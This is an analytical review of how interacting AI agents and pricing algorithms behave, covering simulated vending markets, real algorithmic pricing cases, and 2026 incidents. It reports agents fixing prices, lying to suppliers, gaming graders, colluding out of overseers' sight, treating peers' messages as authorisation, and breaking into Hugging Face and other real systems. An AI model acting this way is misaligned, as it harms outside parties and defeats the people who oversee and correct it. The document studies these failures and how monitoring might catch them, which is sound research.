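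Some invented sales figures show why the agreement was fragile. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split their purchases equally when prices are tied. At \$2.15, each agent sells 10 bottles and makes a profit of \$6.50 a day. An agent that charges \$2.14 while the others charge \$2.15 sells all 30 and makes \$19.20.

If the others match the lower price the next day, each agent earns \$6.40 a day from then on. The cheat has gained \$12.70 and loses only 10 cents a day, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. If the others punished the cheat by selling at cost, the gain would be gone in two days. Matching a small price cut, as Opus 5 did, is therefore a weak deterrent.

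Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that Sol, which had started the deal and broken it, finished with a slightly higher balance than Opus 5.

Broken promises are a bad sign if people want agents to make reliable agreements, but customers benefit when sellers abandon a price-fixing agreement. A count of broken agreements therefore combines conduct that harms only another cartel member with conduct that would also ruin a legitimate deal.

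In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four games, but all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A test that covered only how the competitors treated each other would have missed this behavior.

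### What agents do when they know it is a simulation

The agents in these games often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs discussed this problem in a talk (AI Engineer, 2026). The tests may show how an agent would treat real customers, or only how it behaves when it believes nobody can get hurt.

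Knowing that it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and once declined to collude because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed more worried about the consequences than the ethics. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, often gave ethical reasons instead.

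This difference matters if the models' written reasoning reflects why they act. An agent that avoids collusion only because it expects punishment may collude when it thinks nobody is checking. Fable 5 was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do.

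### Do more capable models handle conflict better?

The server experiment is the best support for this claim. The newer Claude models settled sooner, and Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce. Anthropic thinks this difference is partly because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that can figure out why another is undoing its work has a chance to talk to it instead of retaliating.

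But greater ability also makes an agent better at winning by force. Mythos-class models often succeeded in locking out the others before they made peace, and Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities. The models differed in training as well as capability, so the experiment can't show which produced the truces. Each episode also used three copies of one model, which may understand each other more easily than agents from different developers would.

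The Arena results give the claim little support. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5 as the company's most capable model on general release. Yet Fable 5 had formed more cartels than the less capable Opus 4.8 and finished behind it in the Arena. The same system card called Opus 5 Anthropic's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, but in the Arena Opus 5 broke more agreements than either of its rivals. These two results are compatible because the audit and the Arena measure different things, but they show that a good score on a developer's own audit is not enough to predict how a model will treat competitors.

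Success at running a business alone doesn't reliably predict success against rivals either. The table compares average final balances for the two most recent rounds.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | About \$7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | \$9,619 | About \$7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | \$10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | \$7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | \$8,094 |

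GPT-6 Sol came first both alone and in the Arena. In two pairs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, the model that earned more alone earned less than the other in the Arena. These differences are small and there were few games, so they may be due to chance.

"Handling conflict better" can also mean different things in the two experiments. Ending the conflict on the server was good for nearly everyone, but the simplest way to end a price war in the Arena is to form a cartel, at the customers' expense. GPT-5.5's behavior was best for customers because it kept competing.

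### Does training against exploitation make an agent exploitative?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides the most direct evidence. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

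Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than \$9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

One likely explanation is that a score based only on profit rewards both honest caution and dishonesty. Suppose a supplier asks too much for a case of drinks. An agent can save money by checking other suppliers and walking away, or by inventing a lower quote. Both improve its balance, so training that rewards the balance will reinforce both unless it also penalises lies.

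However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against exploitation. Anthropic removed the business training at the same time, and Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways that affected its behaviour. The final balances at two reasoning settings also show that some of Opus 4.8's poor results had another likely cause.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
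|---|---|---|---|
| High | \$7,971 | \$5,787 | −27% |
| Max | \$10,937 | \$2,992 | −73% |

At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory more often and had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things sooner. The smaller gap at the High setting is probably a better guide to how much the change in training hurt performance, though it may also include other effects.

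Some misbehaviour remained. Anthropic reports that Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning conduct discussed in other recent system cards, but Andon Labs' own post describes price-fixing and threats by Opus 4.8. So the training that Anthropic removed can't be the only source of such behaviour. Price-fixing may be an effective strategy that a capable model can find for itself when its only goal is profit.

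In other models, the two traits did not always occur together. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 lied and formed cartels, yet earned less than Opus 4.7 when running a business alone. GPT-5.5's result shows that a model can compete successfully without joining a cartel, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 was honest in every other respect.

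Leaving out the business training also reduces safety. An agent that believes scammers can lose its user's money, and an attacker might use the same weakness to influence its other decisions. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thezvi argues that removing the training has its own consequences and that models need to learn to deal with adversarial games. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

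A better test would start with four copies of one model. The first would learn only to recognise scams, the second only to maximise profit, and the third to do both. The fourth would get neither kind of training. If the first copy lied to honest suppliers more often than the fourth, that would be good evidence that learning to resist exploitation can itself make an agent exploitative.

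## What pricing and trading algorithms have done in real markets

Real markets lack the simplifications of the simulated ones, and they provide the longest record of independent automated systems interacting at scale. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithmic pricing as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices" and reports its use in travel, entertainment, retail and ride-sharing.

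Most of these programs are much simpler than today's AI agents. Many follow a fixed rule and can't plan or send messages. Their behavior in real markets is therefore better evidence of what happens when automated systems react to one another than of how language-model agents will behave.

### A textbook priced at \$23 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at \$35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost \$1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's \$23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

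The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were each setting their price as a multiple of the other's. Profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at \$23 Million on Amazon*. When both had updated their prices once, each price had changed by a factor of

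$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

so it had risen by almost 27%. The table applies the two rules to the price that Eisen first reported.

| Round | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | \$1.73 million | \$2.20 million |
| 1 | \$2.19 million | \$2.79 million |
| 5 | \$5.68 million | \$7.22 million |
| 10 | \$18.65 million | \$23.70 million |

The tenth round matches the peak of \$23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and lowered its price.

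Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, stay constant if it is exactly 1, and shrink if it is below 1. Since profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% made prices keep growing. The errors in the scheduler example grew for the same reason.

Neither rule is absurd on its own. Against a seller with a fixed price of \$40, profnath would have charged \$39.93 and bordeebook \$50.82. Perhaps bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have had to buy profnath's to fill an order. Testing either program against a fixed price would not have revealed the problem, but a maximum price in either program would have stopped it. The case isn't collusion in any useful sense, because neither seller earned anything from a price of \$23 million.

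### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The sequence was roughly as follows:

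1. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers.
2. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm that wanted to protect its shareholdings started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract, a bet on the later value of the S&P 500 share index.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
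4. These traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. An automatic five-second halt in E-mini trading gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover.
6. Meanwhile, the fall had spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and a few shares changed hands for a penny.

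The selling program made this worse because it sold faster as trading volume rose. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, it sells 18,000, even though nobody new wants to buy. The actual program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same firm, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

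In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. For the version published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared records of individual trades on 6 May with those from the previous three days and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

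These findings are compatible because a trader that never holds contracts for long is useful when other people want to buy them, but adds to the selling when nobody does. Someone who had watched these programs only on calm days would have had little warning of the added selling.

How much each cause contributed remains in dispute. According to WatersTechnology, the regulators named the firm's sale as the trigger, while in *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to show that "there was no one culprit". US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them). Even with complete trading records, nobody can determine how much each of these mattered, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

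### Petrol stations in Germany

A crash is visible to everyone, but a small, lasting rise in prices is not. The best-known evidence of one comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they had to infer it:

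1. They chose markers that software should change: how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival.
2. They looked for structural breaks, dates at which a station's markers changed abruptly and stayed different. Most breaks came around the time the software became widely available.
3. They compared the stations' margins, the difference between price and cost, before and after adoption.

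A simple comparison could mislead, because a station might adopt software at the same time as it hires a better manager. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins did not change when stations with no local competitor adopted a pricing algorithm. In places with two competing stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28% if both did. For a station that earned 8 cents a litre, that would be an increase of a little over 2 cents.

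This pattern counts against the most innocent explanation, that the software predicts demand better. Better prediction should also have raised margins at a station with no competitor, and at a station whose competitor had not adopted the software. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted it, which suggests that the programs gradually learned to avoid undercutting each other.

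Other explanations remain. Software that detects a price cut within minutes makes undercutting less profitable, even if the software never learns anything. Two stations might also have bought their software from the same company, which would make hub-and-spoke collusion possible, where a supplier coordinates the firms that use its product. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, discuss this possibility in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), written for competition lawyers. Price records alone can't distinguish between these explanations or directly show what the stations' owners intended.

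The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) accepts the petrol result as a sign that algorithmic collusion happens in real markets. It adds that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning programs pose elsewhere.

### Online shops

Coordination between sellers' programs can even help customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates sellers whose programs set both a price and an advertising bid. When customers found it hard to search for alternatives, the programs learned to bid less for advertising. This lowered the sellers' costs, and prices fell below the competitive level.

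Suppose two sellers of phone cases each spend \$3 on advertising for every sale, mostly to appear above the other. If both cut their bids to \$1, they keep roughly the same positions and each saves \$2 a sale. Because each sale now costs them less, they can earn more by lowering their prices somewhat and selling more cases. The platform collects less from advertising but earns commission on the extra sales.

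Data from Amazon fitted the prediction. As customers' estimated search costs rose, the link between heavy use of algorithms and price shifted towards lower prices. This correlation is weaker evidence of cause than the petrol study, because products that are hard to search for may differ in other ways. It still shows why a regulator should not assume that coordinating algorithms always raise prices.

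### RealPage and American rents

The largest legal fight over pricing software concerns a different arrangement, in which competing landlords get rent recommendations from software sold by one Texas company, RealPage. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly \$360M to renters*). The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025.

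The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, renewals and empty flats, and that two RealPage products used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. It also alleges that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for RealPage's users.

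Suppose two similar apartment buildings face each other, and one has ten empty apartments. A pricing program with only that building's records and the public advertisements might recommend a lower rent, in case the other building is short of tenants too. If the program also had the other building's records, it might find that the other building is nearly full and has just renewed its leases at 5% more. It could then recommend keeping the rent the same, and renters would not get the lower rent.

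RealPage denies wrongdoing. In the company's statement on the settlement, its lawyer defended its past use of nonpublic data and said the data was aggregated and anonymised.

The RealPage case differs from the petrol stations because, as the government describes it, one company takes confidential data from many competitors and recommends prices to all of them. The alleged unlawful agreements are the landlords' contracts to share data and use the software, so prosecutors don't need to show that any program learned to collude. Separate pricing programs can match each other's visible prices without shared data or a contract. The case is therefore evidence about what people can do with a shared service, but it provides little evidence about whether independent AI agents will learn to coordinate.

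The remedies differ for the same reason. Under its settlement with the federal government, RealPage:

- may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions;
- may train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases;
- must let landlords reject its recommendations;
- must apply the same limit to price cuts as to price rises;
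- must accept a monitor for three years.

The fourth term addresses a ratchet effect. If software let rents rise by 5% a week but fall by only 2%, rents would drift upwards even if demand rose and fell equally. None of these terms would affect two petrol stations whose programs read each other's posted prices.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). It involves no damages or admission of wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025).

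In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements in the renters' case, worth \$359,925,000. The case continues against other defendants, according to the renters' lawyers in Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. RealPage has not settled, and the companies that have settled deny the allegations. The court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so the size of the payment does not measure how much the software raised rents.

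State cases also remain open. In July, a judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders but could not bring claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. One of the five, the District of Columbia, was due to go to trial in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge there has cancelled the date.

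### Who set the price?

Landlords did not have to follow RealPage's recommendations, which makes it harder to say who set the rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that Willow Bridge, a property manager with more than 240,000 flats, reviewed the recommendations daily and used them to set rents. An outsider who saw only the final rents couldn't tell whether a manager had accepted a recommendation, changed it or ignored it.

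*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* compares the prices that an algorithm recommended for rooms at nine hotels with the prices that human managers then set. Changing a price takes a manager some effort, so managers may ignore a recommendation that would bring only a small gain. In the study's model, the algorithm responds by biasing its recommendations. For example, if the best price is \$105 and the manager won't bother to move from \$100, an algorithm might recommend \$110. The manager then can't assume that the recommended price is the best one, and the resulting prices are worse for both the manager's objective and the algorithm's.

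A pricing algorithm can still influence prices when a person approves each one, but a bad price may not be the one the algorithm recommended. Researchers who want to assign responsibility therefore need records of the recommendations as well as the prices.

### How real effects compare with simulated ones

The petrol study is the easiest to compare with experiments on language-model sellers. The table converts prices from two of those experiments into margins.

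| Sellers | Rise in margin | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Two petrol stations, one adopts software | None | Margin without adoption |
| Two petrol stations, both adopt | 28% | Margin without adoption |
| Two patient agents (Keppo and colleagues) | About 70% | Competitive margin |
| Four DeepSeek agents (Lee) | About 55% | Competitive margin |
| Four Claude agents (Lee) | About 175% | Competitive margin |

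The real effect is smaller, but the last column shows why the comparison is uncertain. Nobody knows the competitive price for a German petrol station. If the stations already charged more than that before they bought the software, they ended up more than 28% above the competitive level. Misidentifying which stations had adopted the software would also tend to make the measured effect too small. On the other hand, the real effect may be smaller because drivers can go elsewhere, while the simulated customers had only the sellers in the experiment.

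The petrol station and simulation results are more consistent on who has to take part for margins to rise. Petrol stations' margins rose only when both competitors adopted pricing algorithms. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, replacing one of the two patient agents with a short-sighted one cut the rise in margin from about 70% to 32%.

Both kinds of evidence suggest that the speed of selling matters in crashes. Slower trading softened the fall in Kohli's simulation of automated advisers too. But that simulation has no high-frequency traders whose trading with each other could make a selling program speed up, so it can't reproduce that part of the crash.

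The textbook's price rise resembles the result of Lee's simulation, in which prices set by four GPT-5 nano sellers drifted too high with no human there to intervene. The textbook's price on Amazon had passed \$23 million before a seller intervened.

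## Field trials and incidents involving several AI agents

Unlike most pricing and trading programs, language-model agents can negotiate, send email and write code. A few reports from 2026 describe what happened when several of them did so outside a simulation.

### Agents that traded their users' belongings

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their possessions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the market worked:

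1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. Each agent received instructions based on the interview and a budget of \$100.
3. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.
4. The employees met and exchanged the goods.

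The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But some agents made mistakes that their users would have caught. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market to test whether a stronger model gets better terms. Only one version led to real exchanges. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

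People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was \$12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for \$38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for \$65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

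The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as people with stronger agents did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

If a seller upgrades to Opus, the price rises by \$2.68, but if the buyer then upgrades too, it falls back to within 23 cents of where it started. Each user has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, but much of the advantage disappears when everyone does. The extra deals might still make the upgrades worthwhile.

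The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Every agent was a Claude model, so the trial tested agents of different abilities but not agents from different developers.

### Agents on shared servers and social platforms

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a more hostile setting. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory, the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines, and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses.

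Most of the failures involved people misleading an agent, but in some cases agents passed unsafe practices or defamatory claims to each other. Contact between agents sometimes helped protect them, as when they coordinated over suspicious requests.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weaknesses and did not estimate failure rates. They also let people other than an agent's owner message it directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, but the two groups were on separate Discord servers, so the study provides limited evidence about how agents using different models interact.

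People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, but the agents rarely used these check-ins to pursue a goal independently. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Software faults may partly explain this, since scheduled tasks often failed early in the study.

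Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. But registrations don't show how many agents were active, or how many were choosing what to post. Someone can tell their agent exactly what to write, and the researchers in this study had to set up their agents' access to Moltbook by hand.

An argument between two agents on such a platform could therefore be an argument between their owners. To tell which it is, researchers need to know whether a scheduled check, another agent's post or a human instruction prompted each message. Timing can help, because scheduled checks happen at regular intervals and human instructions usually don't.

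### How separate agents at OpenAI formed a group

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this or to work together. Each agent had its own hacking exercise, which was to exploit a flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned an internal service for installing software into a message board:

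- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note on the service asking others for a missing file. Other agents later used the service to exchange information.
- **4–8 July:** Heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the managers who handled the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.
- **8 July:** Agents in a new round of tests created another message board.
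- **10–13 July:** Agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared them with the group, and broke into the company's systems.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and it traced the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

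The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible exercise, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. Agents then divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

The agents also developed rules for working together, which let them veto a plan, claim responsibility for a shared file or ask others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Other agents disrupted their peers' work and ignored requests to stop.

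Much of this was successful cooperation, if judged only by how the agents treated each other. But OpenAI had meant them to work independently, so it was also collusion, and it harmed a company outside the group.

### Why the agents joined

Impossible exercises were one cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the exercises (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

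A false belief also contributed to the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the exercises. But they thought an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

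Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent's assignment, or the division of labour | 25 |
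| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents therefore had their own reasons to join the attack, but their peers' behaviour could help them justify it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats that had been accepted into a shared record.

Agents also treated messages from their peers as if they carried authority. One agent paused because its instructions didn't cover damage to real systems. Another then posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

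Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. Some of them did so under pressure from their peers. These agents were cooperating with other agents at the expense of the people who gave them their tasks.

Some other agents read the board and refused to take part. One wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but asked the group first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But such objections rarely changed much. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

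The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, deliberately deceived them.

### Messages left for agents in other runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that month. It was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyberattack filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into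 a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

Although the runs were supposed to be independent, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to use accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that some of these agents thought they had found a competitor, while others recognised another copy of themselves.

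This contact makes the results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages may not be reliable failure rates, because a later agent's behaviour may have depended on what an earlier one left behind. One unusual run could have led to unsanctioned actions in several others. A fair comparison would require completely separate runs.

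AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, and it couldn't determine when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible within its intended scope. The error can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

### Does safety carry over from single agents to groups?

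Anderson concludes from these incidents that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe. Agrawal and colleagues' result on corrigibility shows this is possible in theory. Anderson's clearest practical example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers divided the work among several Claude agents so that each part looked harmless, and monitoring that examined the parts separately missed the harm.

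Anderson also argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and so has more reason to recruit others. In the Hugging Face incident, agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the argument predicts, but the group kept to the modest goal of passing its tests.

The incident is good evidence that groups can be more capable than their members. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. For example, an agent could set up a program to report back to the board after its run had ended, which was useful only if other agents were still there to read the report.

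The evidence that contact made the agents behave worse is weaker. As Anderson acknowledges, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The investigators' data covered only agents that had used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. A proper test would run the same agents on the same exercises with and without a way to communicate.

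The agents also lacked many of the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and its monitors of the agents' reasoning "did not run" on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

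An invented example shows how much such a reduction could help a group. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way around its restrictions and sharing it. Among 1,200 independent agents, at least one will almost certainly do so. If safeguards reduce each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 11% for 1,200 agents, but it is still about 86% for 20,000. Real figures would differ because copies of one model don't fail independently. Still, a safeguard that looks strong in tests of one agent may be too weak for thousands of agents that can share what they find.

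Because copies of a model can fail together, Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different family. He also points out that developers' published safety tests include very little on groups. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation he found was Vending-Bench Arena.

### What better incident reports would show

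These cases provide almost no evidence about how agents from different developers interact. All the agents in Project Deal and the espionage campaign were Claude models, and as far as the investigators could tell, those in the Hugging Face attack were all OpenAI models.

AISI's tests may include one exception. Noqta (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used access to a GitHub account that another agent had left exposed. If AISI counted leaving it exposed as one of the 19 actions, the other agent ran on Mythos 5, because both of Sol's actions happened in a single run. Even so, the contact was one-way, and the two agents never negotiated or made an agreement.

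Brief accounts of an incident can misrepresent how agents interacted. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), describes agents that "autonomously coordinated for months". This suggests a single lasting group, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face began running in July, after OpenAI had erased the earlier messages. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls thinking that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled descriptions of something more ordinary.

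*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need records of an agent's tool use and written reasoning. To explain an interaction, they would also need to know:

- which messages each agent had read before it acted, and who or what had sent them;
- which model each agent ran on, and which safeguards were active;
- which actions a human had prompted;
- how many similar agents had the same opportunity and did not join in.

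The last item is easy to overlook because agents that do nothing unusual rarely appear in incident reports. Without it, nobody can tell whether 700 attackers were most of the agents that could have joined or a small minority.

Wijk and colleagues could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them because OpenAI held both sets of records. If agents from two companies caused an incident together, each company would normally have only its own agents' records, and investigators would need both sets to find out which agents had influenced which.

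## Rules and institutions for interacting AI systems

Some rules have worked in experiments, such as making agents read their messages before checkout or giving a team a lead. In both cases, one operator controlled the platform and every agent on it. Agents that work for different people need rules that each agent has a reason to follow even when its user would gain by breaking them. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed many such rules, which combine Perrier's four levers in different ways, but have tested only a few.

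### Public rules with penalties

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues set out a framework called *Institutional AI*, which starts from the difference between a norm and a rule. A norm states what an agent must do, and a rule also states what happens if it doesn't. A prompt that tells an agent not to collude is only a norm, so it works only if the agent is disposed to obey it.

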